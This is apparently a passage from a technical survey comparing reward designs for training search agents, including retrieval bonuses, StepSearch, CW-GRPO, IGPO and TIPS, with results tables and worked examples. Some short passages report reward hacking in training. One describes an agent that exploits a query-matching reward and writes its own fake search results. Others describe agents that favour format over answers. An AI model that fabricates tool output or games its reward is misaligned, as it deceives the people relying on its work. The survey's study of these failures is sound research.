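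General-purpose models also seem to search more when results are poor. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) gave six already trained models a noisy collection of web text in place of an up-to-date Wikipedia. Accuracy on answerable questions fell only from 71.4% to 70.1%, but the cost per correct response rose to about 3.6 times its previous level. Xie and colleagues attribute the increase to additional searches, although their cost measure also includes the length of the retrieved text. On *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025), a set of hard research questions with a fixed collection of documents, most proprietary models made one to three fewer searches per question when a stronger engine replaced BM25.

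These finished models behave like the BM25 agent and unlike the one trained on random passages. Their persistence can be reasonable, because after two bad results an agent can't easily tell a weak engine, where more searching helps, from a useless one.

### A bonus for retrieving the answer

An outcome-only reward gives nothing to an attempt that finds the right passage and then misreads it. Jin and colleagues tried to correct this by adding a bonus, λ_r, for attempts whose retrieved text contained the reference answer word for word. Their reward already included λ_f for correct format.

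| Final answer | Format | Answer appears in retrieved text | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Correct | Makes no difference | 1 |
| Right | Incorrect | Makes no difference | 1 − λ_f |
| Wrong | Correct | Yes | λ_f + λ_r |
| Wrong | Correct | No | λ_f |
| Wrong | Incorrect | Makes no difference | 0 |

They set λ_f to 0.2 for the three-billion-parameter model and 0.4 for the seven-billion-parameter one. They tried 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 for λ_r, and 0.1 worked best for both models. The next table gives average exact match, in percent, for base models under each version of the reward.

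| Model and algorithm | Right answers only | With format reward | With format reward and retrieval bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion, PPO | 30.3 | 38.9 | 34.0 |
| 3 billion, GRPO | 31.2 | 38.2 | 38.5 |
| 7 billion, PPO | 43.1 | 43.4 | 41.9 |
| 7 billion, GRPO | 35.0 | 42.0 | 41.0 |

The bonus lowered the average in three cases and raised it by 0.3 points in the fourth. Jin and colleagues suggest that the agent already learns good queries from the reward for correct answers, since a query that finds the evidence usually leads to a correct answer. They add that matching the exact words of the answer may constrain the agent's searches too tightly and keep it from learning what it otherwise would. Apart from the 4.9-point drop for the smaller model under PPO, the differences are small compared with the gaps of several points between separate runs of Search-R1.

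This was a narrow test of rewarding searches. The bonus applied only when the final answer was wrong, so it could not separate efficient from wasteful searching among successful attempts. It also went to the whole attempt rather than to the search that earned it, so it is not a step-level reward in this report's terms.

Suppose that the smaller model, trained with GRPO, makes five attempts, all in the correct format. One is right, and two of the four wrong attempts retrieved the answer. The rewards are 1, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2. Without the bonus, each wrong attempt would have an advantage of −0.5. With it, the two that retrieved the answer get about −0.33, so training still discourages their good queries, but less strongly. Now suppose that all five are wrong and two of them retrieved the answer. As with ReSearch's format reward, those two get as large an advantage as right answers would,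 and training reinforces everything in them, including the wrong answer at the end.

The bonus also fails to reward the early steps of a multi-hop question. For the question about "Revenge", the first search needs to find a passage naming Empire Distribution, but finding it gets no bonus unless "San Francisco, California" also appears in the retrieved text.

Jin and colleagues found that larger retrieval bonuses made the seven-billion-parameter model worse, and took this as a sign that retrieval rewards are unnecessary. A simpler explanation may be that a large bonus leaves the model little to gain from reading the passage correctly. With λ_f at 0.4 and λ_r at 0.5, the formula gives a reward of 0.9 for a wrong answer after a good search and 1 for a right answer.

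Similar bonuses have helped elsewhere. In *Search and Refine During Think* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025), the agent writes short notes on the passages after each search. It earns a reward of 0.1 when its final answer is wrong but its notes contain the right one. For three-billion-parameter models trained with GRPO, this raised the average from 37.6% to 40.5% for the base version and from 36.0% to 39.6% for the instruction-tuned version. The bonus again goes to the whole attempt, but the agent must pick the fact out of the passages to earn it, which is closer to the skill needed to answer the question.

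*Beyond Outcome Reward* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the two rewards in successive training stages. In the first stage, an attempt earns 1 if the retrieved text contains the answer, even if the agent's final answer is wrong. In the second, only an exact match counts. A three-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model averaged 36.3% with this method, compared with 35.0% when a single stage weighted the two rewards equally and 33.6% with the outcome-only reward. Two-stage training also reduced the share of attempts that skipped searching, repeated a query or contained an invalid one, from 23.4% under the outcome-only reward to 7.0%.

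The first stage, which rewards only retrieving the answer, has to be short. When Wang and colleagues ran it longer, the agent retrieved the answer more and more often, but its exact-match score peaked at around step 50 and then dropped abruptly. Agents that entered the second stage after this drop needed much more training to recover their ability to answer.

Gains of about three points are not large given how much runs vary, but they are some evidence against the idea that rewarding retrieval is useless in general. Whether a bonus helps seems to depend on what it measures and when it applies.

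### Rewarding the format

In the table of averages above, the format reward made far more difference than the retrieval bonus. It helped the smallest base model most, raising its average under PPO from 30.3% to 38.9%. Nearly all of this gain came from multi-hop questions. Scores rose from 8.8% to 32.3% on Bamboogle and from 4.9% to 15.0% on MuSiQue, but only from 40.6% to 42.8% on Natural Questions.

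The lower scores on Bamboogle and MuSiQue are close to the 8.0% and 4.7% that a model of this size gets from a single round of retrieval. Without the format reward, the agent may have learned to search once and then answer.

The format reward does not depend on searching, because the format checker accepts an attempt with reasoning and an answer but no queries. It does require a block of reasoning before every query and every answer, so the agent must write something about each set of passages before it acts again. This may help a small model identify the part of the question that is still unanswered. Jin and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, which is that base models are poor at following the instructions for calling the search engine and the reward trains them to do it correctly.

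If that explanation is right, instruction-tuned models should gain less, and the two smaller ones do. The three-billion-parameter version gained 0.9 points under PPO and lost 1.7 under GRPO, and the seven-billion-parameter version lost 1.5 and 1.8 points respectively. The pattern changes at 14 billion parameters, where the instruction-tuned model gained more than two points under both algorithms and the base model lost two under PPO. Scores improved in only eight of the twelve comparisons, although Jin and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent. They also found that too large a format reward lowers the final score, because the agent learns to satisfy the format at the expense of the answer.

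### A starting model that rarely searched

Jin and colleagues found that a model specialised in reasoning made a worse search agent than a general model of the same size. They compared DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model. Under PPO, the reasoning model averaged 34.4% and the general model 43.4%. Under GRPO, the reasoning model's training collapsed and it averaged 10.0%, against 42.0% for the general model.

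The reasoning model rarely called the search engine early in training, which Jin and colleagues attribute to weaker instruction-following. With so few searches to reinforce, S stayed close to zero, and under PPO the model was slow to learn to search. An agent trained with an outcome-only reward can therefore end up not searching either because searching did not help or because it hardly ever tried.

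The larger reasoning model, with 14 billion parameters, did learn to search under both algorithms, but it scored lower than the general model, with 43.2% against 45.9% under PPO and 32.1% against 49.1% under GRPO. This may be because the general model wrote better queries.

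## StepSearch: rewarding each search for the documents it finds

The retrieval bonus that Jin and colleagues tried would not reward the search that found Empire Distribution. In the same month, May 2025, *StepSearch* (Zheng, An and colleagues, 2025) described a method that would reward such a search. It scored each search by how much of the needed evidence it added, and deducted points for returning documents the agent had already seen.

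### Sub-questions, reference queries and gold documents

Scoring searches this way requires knowing in advance which documents are needed to answer each question. Zheng and colleagues took their questions from MuSiQue, a dataset in which each question is a chain of two to four single-step questions. Each question therefore comes with its component steps and with gold documents, which annotators marked as containing evidence needed for the answer.

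OpenAI's language model GPT-4o turned each breakdown into a coherent series of sub-questions with answers, then wrote several search queries for each sub-question. For example, one question is who founded the company that distributed the film *UHF*. Its sub-questions would be who distributed the film (Orion Pictures) and who founded Orion Pictures. Zheng and colleagues sent the queries to sources such as Google, Bing and a copy of Wikipedia, and kept only those that got valid results from at least half of the sources. This left about 60,000 reference queries, and they trained on about 19,000 questions.

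When Zheng and colleagues ran the reference queries through E5, the search engine they used in training, the top three results contained only 73% of the gold documents, so an agent could copy the queries exactly and still miss the rest. E5 seems to be the limiting factor, since queries from a different language model did equally well and reranking the results raised the figure to 87%.

### The reward at the end of an attempt

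The final answer earns its F1 score, as in ReSearch. StepSearch adds a reward for queries that resemble the reference queries:

r_key = (1/M) Σ_i max_{j,t} F1(q_t, k_ij).

Here M is the number of sub-questions, q_t is the agent's t-th query, and k_ij is the j-th reference query for sub-question i. For each sub-question, the program finds the best match between any of the agent's queries and any of the reference queries, then averages these matches. A scale factor sets how much the result counts relative to the answer. Matches are scored by shared words, so if the only reference query is "who founded Orion Pictures" and the agent searches for "Orion Pictures founder", the score is 2·2/(3 + 4), or about 0.57, even though the agent's query is just as good.

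The answer also earns its F1 score only if the attempt uses the right tags, ends with exactly one answer and contains at least one round of reasoning and searching. An agent that answers correctly from memory gets no reward, whereas Search-R1 would give it the full reward. A StepSearch agent therefore cannot learn that some questions need no search, and its habit of searching at least once is not evidence that it learned searching was useful. Zheng and colleagues noticed that their agent sometimes searched for information it already had, and asked whether every question needs a search.

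### The reward for each search

Each search earns its information gain minus a redundancy penalty, r_t = G_t − P_t. To compute the gain, the program keeps a record m_i for each gold document i, which starts at zero and holds the best similarity that any retrieved document has reached so far. After search t, let c_i be the best similarity between gold document i and the new results. With n gold documents, the gain is

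G_t = (1/n) Σ_i max(c_i − m_i, 0).

The program then raises m_i to c_i wherever c_i is higher. Similarity runs from 0 to 1 and measures how many words two documents share, with rare words counting for more. The penalty P_t is the share of the search's results that an earlier search had already returned. Zheng and colleagues introduced it because they saw agents repeatedly send queries to confirm what the agents had already found, which used up the budget and made hallucinations worse.

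The table works through an attempt with two gold documents, A and B, and three results per search.

| Search | Similarity to A | Similarity to B | Gain | Repeated results | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 0.1 | (0.6 + 0.1)/2 = 0.35 | 0 of 3 | 0.35 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.7 | (0 + 0.6)/2 = 0.30 | 1 of 3 | 0.30 − 0.33 = −0.03 |

The second search found most of the missing evidence, yet its step-level reward is slightly below zero because it returned one repeated document. The search can still raise the expected total reward if it improves the answer enough. For example, if the answer's expected F1 score rises from 0.2 to 0.7, the answer adds 0.5 and the step-level reward subtracts about 0.03, for a net gain of about 0.47. Such repeats are probably common in multi-hop questions, since consecutive queries often concern related subjects.

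Because the program measures each gain from the previous best, the gains in an attempt add up to the average of the final similarities, here (0.6 + 0.7)/2 = 0.65, and can never exceed 1 however often the agent searches. The total penalty has no limit, and a search that returns only familiar documents loses a full point, as much as a perfect answer earns. StepSearch's per-search reward is for finding evidence, whereas R1-Searcher's first stage rewarded the agent for searching at all. Once the StepSearch agent has the evidence, another search can score at most zero. However, the agent is also rewarded for evidence that does not help, for instance because it already knew the answer.

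StepSearch places each search's reward on the last token of that search and the end-of-attempt reward on the last token of the text. It trains with PPO and masks retrieved text as Search-R1 does. A token's advantage depends on the rewards that come after it, so the reward for a search affects the query and the reasoning that led to it but not later tokens, which improves credit assignment.

In a transcript from early in training, the agent had to name the institution that publishes a quarterly named after the state where Eastwood Park Historic District is located. Its first search found the district. Its second search, for the district's location, returned two of the same three documents. Its third search returned the district's page again, and the agent then correctly answered "University of North Dakota". An outcome-only reward would give this attempt full reward, but StepSearch deducts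 0.67 for the repeated documents in the second search and 0.33 for the one in the third. In a transcript from late in training, on a question about the county where a radio station's home city lies, the agent needed only two searches and retrieved no document twice.

### Accuracy against two baselines

The table shows exact-match scores, in percent, for Qwen2.5 base models with three and seven billion parameters, all searching the 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The Search-R1 rows show results for published models that Zheng and colleagues tested themselves. The PPO rows come from their comparison of algorithms, in which PPO's reward was the F1 score of the final answer.

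| Agent | HotpotQA | 2Wiki | MuSiQue | Bamboogle | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1, 3 billion | 27.2 | 24.8 | 8.1 | 17.6 | 19.4 |
| PPO, 3 billion | 22.3 | 22.5 | 9.0 | 17.6 | 17.9 |
| StepSearch, 3 billion | 32.9 | 33.9 | 18.1 | 32.8 | 29.4 |
| Search-R1, 7 billion | 43.2 | 35.0 | 20.6 | 43.0 | 35.5 |
| PPO, 7 billion | 37.4 | 28.2 | 19.8 | 43.2 | 32.2 |
| StepSearch, 7 billion | 38.0 | 38.5 | 21.6 | 46.7 | 36.2 |

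The comparison with Search-R1 is hard to interpret because the training data differ. Search-R1 trained on about 170,000 questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and StepSearch on 19,000 from MuSiQue. At seven billion parameters, Search-R1 does better on HotpotQA and StepSearch on MuSiQue, as one would expect if each agent did best on the kind of question it was trained on. StepSearch came out level or better with about a ninth of the questions, which is impressive, but its questions also carried much more information. The developers wrote in the first version of *StepSearch* that they did not know how the method would perform with as much data as Search-R1 had.

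ReSearch is a closer match to StepSearch, since it was also trained on MuSiQue and doesn't reward individual searches. Among instruction-tuned models with seven billion parameters, StepSearch averages 34.5% and ReSearch 33.1%. ZeroSearch, which rewards answers and format, averages slightly more than StepSearch, at 35.0%. The first version of the StepSearch paper gave ZeroSearch's average as 25.5%. The published version corrects this figure but still describes StepSearch as consistently better than the earlier methods.

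The comparison with PPO is fairer, since the developers ran both algorithms themselves, presumably on the same questions. For the smaller model, the step-level rewards double the score on MuSiQue, from 9.0% to 18.1%, and add more than ten points on each of the other sets. For the larger model, the MuSiQue score rises only from 19.8% to 21.6%, and the average rises by four points, mostly because of a 10.3-point gain on 2WikiMultiHopQA. The 3.5-point gain on Bamboogle is about four of the set's 125 questions. Zheng and colleagues report one score for each setting, and separate runs of Search-R1 have differed by more than four points.

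The gain for the small model is too large to be due to chance, but its baseline was weak. Jin and colleagues' format reward had brought a model of the same size close to StepSearch's scores on Bamboogle and MuSiQue. The comparison is rough because the training questions were different, but it suggests that small models can get stuck in poor search habits, and that rewarding evidence is one of several ways to correct them.

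### Better searching and its effect on answers

Zheng and colleagues also measured how well the agents searched, using MuSiQue's development questions and a small library of MuSiQue documents. The seven-billion-parameter StepSearch base model made 5,870 searches and retrieved 85.5% of the gold documents, while Search-R1 made 7,585 searches and retrieved 81.4%. They counted 68% of StepSearch's searches as effective, compared with 45% of Search-R1's. With three billion parameters, the two agents searched about equally often, but StepSearch found 83.3% of the gold documents and Search-R1 found 63.9%.

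Better retrieval seems to have improved the answers. On MuSiQue questions with this same library, the larger model's exact match and the share of gold documents it found both rose by 4.1 points. For the smaller model, retrieval rose by about 19 points and exact match by about 16. StepSearch had an advantage in these tests because it had trained with that library.

When Zheng and colleagues replaced the local copy of Wikipedia with Google, the three-billion-parameter StepSearch base model averaged 36.9% over the four question sets, against 28.2% for Search-R1. They take this as evidence that the training generalizes to real search engines, and the small model's results support that. Among the seven-billion-parameter base models, StepSearch had a small lead with the local copy but fell behind with Google, averaging 44.6% against 45.9% for Search-R1.

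### Which part of the reward matters

Zheng and colleagues removed parts of the reward for the larger model and added them one at a time for the smaller one. The table lists both experiments by what the reward contained, with the average exact match percentage over the four sets.

| Reward | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 17.9 | 32.2 |
| Answer and reference queries | 19.9 | 32.4 |
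| Answer and redundancy penalty | 19.0 | Not tested |
| Answer and information gain | 29.8 | Not tested |
| Answer, gain and penalty | 30.0 | 35.7 |
| Answer, reference queries and gain | Not tested | 31.5 |
| Answer, reference queries and penalty | Not tested | 34.0 |
| Everything | 29.4 | 36.2 |

For the smaller model, the information gain accounts for the whole improvement, and the penalty adds almost nothing, whether or not the gain is also used. The penalty seems to matter more for the larger model, because dropping it lowers the average to 31.5%, below the score with no per-search reward. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the penalty does little alone but makes the gain more effective, which fits the results for the larger model but not those for the smaller one.

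The reward for matching reference queries contributes little at either model size. When Zheng and colleagues dropped it from the larger model's reward, scores rose from 38.0% to 40.4% on HotpotQA but fell from 46.7% to 43.2% on Bamboogle and from 21.6% to 20.4% on MuSiQue. These changes roughly cancel and may be noise. So the part of the method that required GPT-4o and 60,000 new queries appears to be the least useful, and the useful part relies on gold documents that MuSiQue already had.

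Used as the only addition to the answer reward, query matching also made training unstable. The model at first learned faster, but then it became incoherent and failed to converge. In one transcript, the agent had to say when the leader who wanted to unify Germany was born. It found Otto von Bismarck, then wrote a query for his birth date with a broken closing tag. The search engine never ran, and the agent wrote its own fake search results. It repeated the malformed query three more times before answering "1 April 1815". (The answer is right, but the reference answer in the dataset is 1862.)

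Zheng and colleagues attribute the collapse to the agent exploiting the format reward. The formula for r_key helps explain this kind of failure. It scores a query's wording regardless of what the query retrieves, and it takes the best match, so extra queries can never lower the score. An agent can't earn information gain this way, because the program computes the gain from the documents the search engine returned.

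In another variant, Zheng and colleagues had the small model write down an answer to each sub-question and rewarded these answers at the end of the attempt. This variant averaged 28.0%, within two points of the versions that scored every search. Most of the benefit may therefore come from including intermediate steps in the reward, and only a little from attaching the reward to the right step.

None of the per-search rewards measure whether the agent understood what it found. In one example, the agent had to name the father of Empress Wang's husband. The first search returned passages about three women of that name, and the second and third passages together gave the expected answer, Yang Xingmi. The agent followed the first passage instead, ran two more searches about the wrong empress and answered incorrectly. Its first search would still have scored high on information gain. Zheng and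 colleagues found that the agent often relies too heavily on the top result, and they list less reflection on retrieved text as a drawback of their method.

### When nobody knows the right documents

StepSearch needs a list of gold documents for each training question. Zheng and colleagues' released code requires these documents to match the ones in the search library exactly. That is feasible for a fixed collection but difficult for the open web, where pages change and many contain the same fact. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that good step-by-step data would be very hard to construct for the open web. The problem is more fundamental for open-ended research because, as *From Simple QA to Deep Research* (2026) points out, such tasks have no single valid method or acceptable answer.

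A fixed list of gold documents can also put valid routes at a disadvantage. Suppose one agent answers correctly using two documents that are not on the list and share few words with the listed ones. Leaving aside the reward for reference queries, it receives 1 for the answer and almost nothing for its searches. Another agent retrieves both gold documents but misreads them, so it receives nothing for the answer and up to 1 for its searches. StepSearch does not deduct anything for the unlisted route, but the first agent's total reward may be no higher than the second's, even though only the first answered correctly. This probably happened rarely in training, where the library held only MuSiQue documents, but it would happen often on the open web.

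Han, Jung and colleagues (2026) object in *Can David Beat Goliath?* that shared words are a noisy measure of whether a search found the evidence, and that a single hit can satisfy the reward. The first objection is fair, but the second is too strong because StepSearch averages the gain over all the gold documents, so finding one of two earns only about half the possible gain. When Han and colleagues retrained StepSearch with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and few attempts per update, it averaged 1.1 searches per question, barely above the minimum its format rule allows. An outcome-only method under the same conditions stopped searching entirely. The format rule may have kept the small agent searching without teaching it to search a second time.

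Han and colleagues' solution is to generate the gold documents automatically. They follow links between Wikipedia pages to get a chain of documents, have a small language model write a question that requires the chain, and keep the question only if the chain is both necessary and sufficient to answer it. Half of the agent's reward comes from the final answer and half from the share of the chain it retrieved during the attempt. Agents with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 22.6% exact match when trained on these questions, compared with 22.0% when trained on HotpotQA's human annotations. With seven billion parameters, the figures were 37.3% and 37.7%. These results suggest that human annotators aren't needed, at least where documents link to one another. But the reward still gives retrieval credit for only one chain of documents per question.

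Other methods base step-level rewards on different signals. *SubSearch* (2026) derives rewards from the model's own state, without an outside annotator, and some methods reward a search for making the right answer more probable. *ARBOR* (2026) uses reusable written criteria and argues that measures like StepSearch's are easy to compute but miss the quality of a search strategy.

### Letting a language model judge each search

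*Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Wang, Xi and colleagues, 2026) presents CW-GRPO, a method that replaces the list of gold documents with a separate language model acting as a judge. After each search, the judge checks whether the results contain relevant evidence that the agent did not already have, and whether the agent's reasoning follows from what it has read. A search passes only if both are true.

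CW-GRPO computes each attempt's advantage from exact match, as ordinary GRPO does. If the attempt succeeded, CW-GRPO then uses the judge's verdicts to redistribute this advantage among the searches, without adding to the reward. When K of the N searches pass, each of those K gets the attempt's advantage multiplied by N/K, and the others get zero. In the "Curious" example, if the attempt's advantage is +1.22 and the judge passes only the first two of the three searches, those two get +1.83 each and the needless query about McComb gets zero.

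Wang and colleagues compared the judge with human annotators on 97 searches from successful attempts, and the two agreed about 95% of the time. The annotations also show that attempts with correct answers can include many useless searches. In attempts with two searches, 3 of 20 searches failed at least one of the two tests, compared with 24 of 42 in attempts with four or more.

The gains in accuracy are modest. On 400 difficult questions, each answered four times, an 8-billion-parameter model averaged 31.4% with CW-GRPO and 29.9% with ordinary GRPO. A 1.7-billion-parameter model went from 21.0% to 22.3%. The larger model did worse than under ordinary GRPO when the judge checked only the evidence (28.6%) or only the reasoning (29.2%). Differences of this size could partly be chance. Training with the judge also took about two-thirds more GPU time (11.7 hours on five GPUs instead of 8.8 hours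 on four).

When an attempt fails, CW-GRPO does not use the judge and gives every search the same negative advantage. Wang and colleagues think it is too hard to tell which searches were to blame. A search may find nothing because the library lacks the document, and a query that looks redundant may be a sensible check on ambiguous evidence. This is also an argument against StepSearch's redundancy penalty, which treats checking and aimless repetition alike. But under CW-GRPO, a good first search in a failed attempt still counts against the agent. StepSearch can reward that search because it is given the documents that the question required.

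CW-GRPO also needs a reference answer to decide which attempts succeeded. If the questions have short, checkable answers, it could train an agent on the open web without anyone listing the right pages. For a research task with many acceptable answers, the judge would have to assess the result as well as the searches, and its mistakes would affect the reward itself.

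## IGPO and TIPS: rewarding a search for making the right answer more likely

StepSearch needs a list of gold documents for every training question, and CW-GRPO needs a second model to judge each search. Other methods need only the reference answer, which outcome-only training already uses. A language model assigns a probability to any text, so a program can compute the probability of the right answer before and after each search and reward the agent for the change. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2026) trained search agents this way in *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization* and named the method IGPO.

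### How IGPO scores a search

After each search, the program temporarily adds a stock line of reasoning (there is now enough information to answer) to the end of the attempt so far, followed by the reference answer. It then reads off the probability the model gives to each token of the reference answer, without having the model generate any text.

Wang and colleagues describe the reward as a rise in probability, but their formula uses logarithms. If the reference answer has L tokens, a_1 to a_L, the score after search t is

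Φ_t = (1/L) Σ_j log π(a_j | text up to search t, a_1, …, a_(j−1)),

where π is the model's probability, and search t earns Φ_t − Φ_(t−1). Dividing by L makes answers of different lengths comparable.

Suppose the reference answer is a single token whose probability is 0.05 before any search, 0.20 after the first search and 0.60 after the second. The reward for the first search is ln(0.20/0.05) = ln 4, or about 1.386. The reward for the second is ln(0.60/0.20) = ln 3, or about 1.099, which brings the total to about 2.485. If the reward were the change in probability instead of log probability, the rewards would be 0.15 and 0.40, so the second search would have the larger one.

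Logarithms measure proportional change, so a search that raises the probability of the right answer from 0.0001 to 0.001 gets the same reward as one that raises it from 0.1 to 1. This is useful in the early steps of a multi-hop question, when the right answer is still improbable, but it also means a search can get a large reward while the right answer remains unlikely. The choice between logarithms and probabilities mattered little in Wang and colleagues' tests, where a seven-billion-parameter agent averaged 60.2% with logarithms and 59.4% with probabilities.

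In one IGPO transcript, the agent had to say whether *College Lovers* or *The Dixie Flyer* had the younger director. It first searched for the films' release dates, which lowered the score by 0.80. It then looked up the directors' birth years, which raised the score by 0.42. Finally, it mistook the director born earlier for the younger one and answered incorrectly. An outcome-only reward gives this attempt no reward, but IGPO still rewards the search for the birth years.

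The measure assumes that the reference answer is the only right one. For the question "Who is the author of Childhood?", the reference answer is Leo Tolstoy, so a search that found a memoir of the same title by Nathalie Sarraute earned −0.81. An outcome-only reward would also have marked the answer wrong, but IGPO additionally penalises the search that led to it. Wang and colleagues consider ambiguous questions the main reason IGPO scored below ordinary GRPO on about 3.6% of test questions.

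### When every attempt fails

IGPO mainly targets groups of attempts that all fail, from which an agent learns nothing under GRPO with an outcome-only reward. Such groups are common early in training. In a run with a three-billion-parameter model, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) found in *IG-Search* that every attempt failed on about 58% of questions at the first training step and 10% at step 200. Information gain usually differs between attempts even when all the answers are wrong, so the agent can still learn which searches were better.

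Wang and colleagues normalise search rewards and answer rewards separately. For each kind, they subtract the group's mean from every reward and divide by the group's standard deviation. Each token in a turn then receives the sum of the normalised rewards from that turn to the end of the attempt, so a search gets credit for later gains that it made possible.

As with ReSearch's format reward, dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the gains. If two attempts make one search each, the normalised rewards are +1 and −1 whether the gains are 1.386 and 0 or 0.01 and 0. In a group where every answer is wrong, an accidental difference between two useless searches can therefore train the agent as strongly as a real difference.

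The tests used instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with Google as the search engine and allowed up to ten turns per question. The table gives F1 scores in percent, averaged over seven question sets. These scores cannot be compared with the exact-match scores of other systems.

| Reward | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only (ordinary GRPO) | 32.3 | 51.9 |
| Information gain only | 34.6 | 53.5 |
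| Both | 48.9 | 60.2 |

The gain from adding the search reward is about twice as large for the smaller model, as one would expect if the benefit comes from groups that would otherwise provide no training signal. More surprisingly, the second row shows that agents rewarded only for their searches did slightly better than agents rewarded only for right answers. Presumably the models could already give the answer once they had the evidence, and mainly needed to learn how to find that evidence.

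Wang and colleagues take the second row as a sign that agents do not exploit the search reward. Accuracy is a weak test of this, because an agent can search needlessly and still answer correctly. Under equal conditions, IGPO agents do search more, and their searches are more repetitive.

### TIPS: a frozen copy as the teacher

IGPO computes the probabilities with the model that it is training. Xie, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *TIPS*, use a separate teacher, which is a frozen copy of the agent that they replace with a newer copy every 200 steps. The score of a text S is

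Φ(S) = log Σ_m p_teach(A_m | S),

where A_1, A_2 and so on are the acceptable answers, and a search earns α times the change in Φ. The factor α keeps the average search reward at around 0.2, well below the reward of 1 for a right answer. Training uses PPO and costs about 12% more computation than PPO alone.

Xie and colleagues compared TIPS with an outcome-only reward and with a flat bonus, a small fixed reward for every valid search. The table shows exact match, in percent, for the seven-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model trained with PPO under each reward. The average also includes TriviaQA and PopQA.

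| Reward | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | 2Wiki | MuSiQue | Bamboogle | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 42.0 | 34.5 | 32.9 | 8.9 | 35.4 | 37.3 |
| Answer and flat bonus | 42.4 | 26.5 | 22.8 | 6.9 | 11.2 | 29.5 |
| TIPS | 43.4 | 43.0 | 43.0 | 17.1 | 36.8 | 41.7 |

TIPS gains most over outcome-only training on the multi-hop datasets HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, where the agent makes more searches that need to be distinguished as good or bad. Some of this gap exists because the baseline trained badly: the outcome-only agent's accuracy on multi-hop questions fell partway through training and only partly recovered. TIPS also raised the average scores of four other models by 7% to 34% relative to outcome-only training.

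The results depended heavily on the choice of teacher. When Xie and colleagues replaced the frozen copy with Llama 3.1 8B, the average fell to 29.0%. They also tried a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that they had already trained with TIPS. It was a better search agent than the model in training, but with it as the teacher the average was only slightly higher, at 30.0%. Both results are well below the outcome-only score. Xie and colleagues suggest that a passage that helps one model towards the answer may not help another.

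### Why a detour earns nothing extra

Suppose the agent whose probability went from 0.05 to 0.20 to 0.60 makes another search between those two, which finds misleading passages and lowers the probability to 0.10. The three searches now earn ln 4, ln 0.5 and ln 6, or 1.386, −0.693 and 1.792. The total is still 2.485, because the third search earns back the 0.693 lost on the second. The agent therefore can't increase its total reward by lowering the probability and then raising it again.

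This works for any score that depends only on the text so far. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell proved a general theorem about such scores, which they called potentials. Let Φ(s) be the potential of state s, and let γ be the discount, the factor by which training reduces the weight of a reward for each step of delay. For moving from state s_t to s_(t+1), the agent earns an extra reward of

F_t = γΦ(s_(t+1)) − Φ(s_t).

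Over an attempt with T steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

Σ_t γ^t F_t = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0),

because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the potential is zero at the end of every attempt, only −Φ(s_0) is left. That amount depends on the question but not on anything the agent does. All attempts at a question therefore gain the same extra amount, and whatever policy was best under the original reward is still best.

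The proof holds only if the extra reward uses the same discount as training, the final potential is zero, and the potential is a fixed function of the state.

Under the second condition, an agent that finds the evidence gets no more extra reward in total than one that never searches. In the example, the potential just before the agent answers is ln 0.60, or −0.511. Setting it to zero at the end adds 0.511, so the extra rewards total 2.996. If the agent answers at once, without searching, the potential goes straight from ln 0.05 to zero, and the extra reward is also 2.996. Searching is therefore worthwhile only if it leads to a right answer often enough, as under an outcome-only reward.

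Xie and colleagues designed TIPS to meet these conditions. It uses no discounting, sets the final potential to zero, and keeps the teacher fixed within each attempt. Replacing the teacher changes the potential, but this happens only between batches, and the critic then needs some time to adjust.

On this account, TIPS's 4.4-point lead must come from learning the same task better, not from a reward that favours a different policy. With TIPS's settings, a perfect critic would subtract the extra rewards and leave every advantage estimate unchanged, so the benefit must depend on the critic being imperfect. The theorem also does not guarantee that training finds the best policy. It applies to both the Llama teacher and the frozen copy, yet the agent with the Llama teacher ended up far worse than one with no teacher.

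### Where IGPO departs from the conditions

IGPO does not discount, but it leaves out the last step, so the best policy can change. In the example, the agent keeps the 2.485 for its searches even if it then answers incorrectly, while an agent that answers from memory earns nothing extra.

How much this matters depends on the question. If the agent already gives the right answer a probability of 0.95, a search that raises it to 0.99 earns only 0.04. If the probability starts at 0.20, a search can earn far more, but that search would usually be worthwhile under an outcome-only reward too. The distortion is greatest on questions the agent has almost no chance of answering correctly. A search that raises the probability from 0.0001 to 0.01 earns 4.6, although the agent will still almost certainly answer incorrectly.

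Normalisation then changes the totals again. If the direct attempt and the one with the detour are in the same group, their five search rewards have a mean of 0.994 and a standard deviation of 0.872. After normalisation, the direct attempt's two searches add up to (2.485 − 2·0.994)/0.872, or about +0.57, and the detour's three add up to (2.485 − 3·0.994)/0.872, or about −0.57. The two attempts earned the same total reward but now have opposite totals, because normalisation subtracts the mean once for each search.

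Subtracting the group mean discourages unnecessary searching when that mean is positive. But if the average search in the group made the right answer less likely, the mean is negative, and subtracting it gives a positive reward to a search that changes nothing. Whether an extra search is rewarded therefore depends partly on the results of the other attempts.

### IG-Search: real results against random ones

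IGPO measures the change over a whole turn, which includes the agent's reasoning as well as the search results. Liang and colleagues' IG-Search tries to isolate the effect of the results. After each search, it computes the log-probability of the reference answer with the real documents in place. It then repeats the calculation three times, each time replacing those documents, and the agent's notes on them, with documents and notes from unrelated questions. The search's information gain is the first value minus the average of the other three.

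In one transcript, the agent had to name the father of the "father of modern experimental psychology." Its search returned a passage stating that Wilhelm Wundt was the son of Maximilian Wundt. The log-probability of the right answer was −1.82 per token with this passage and −3.54 with random documents, a gain of 1.72.

Liang and colleagues adjust the gain before adding it to the advantages of the query's own tokens. They multiply it by 0.3, divide it by the number of tokens in the query, and set it to zero if its absolute value is below 0.5. They also compress gains above 3 and reduce negative values to a tenth.

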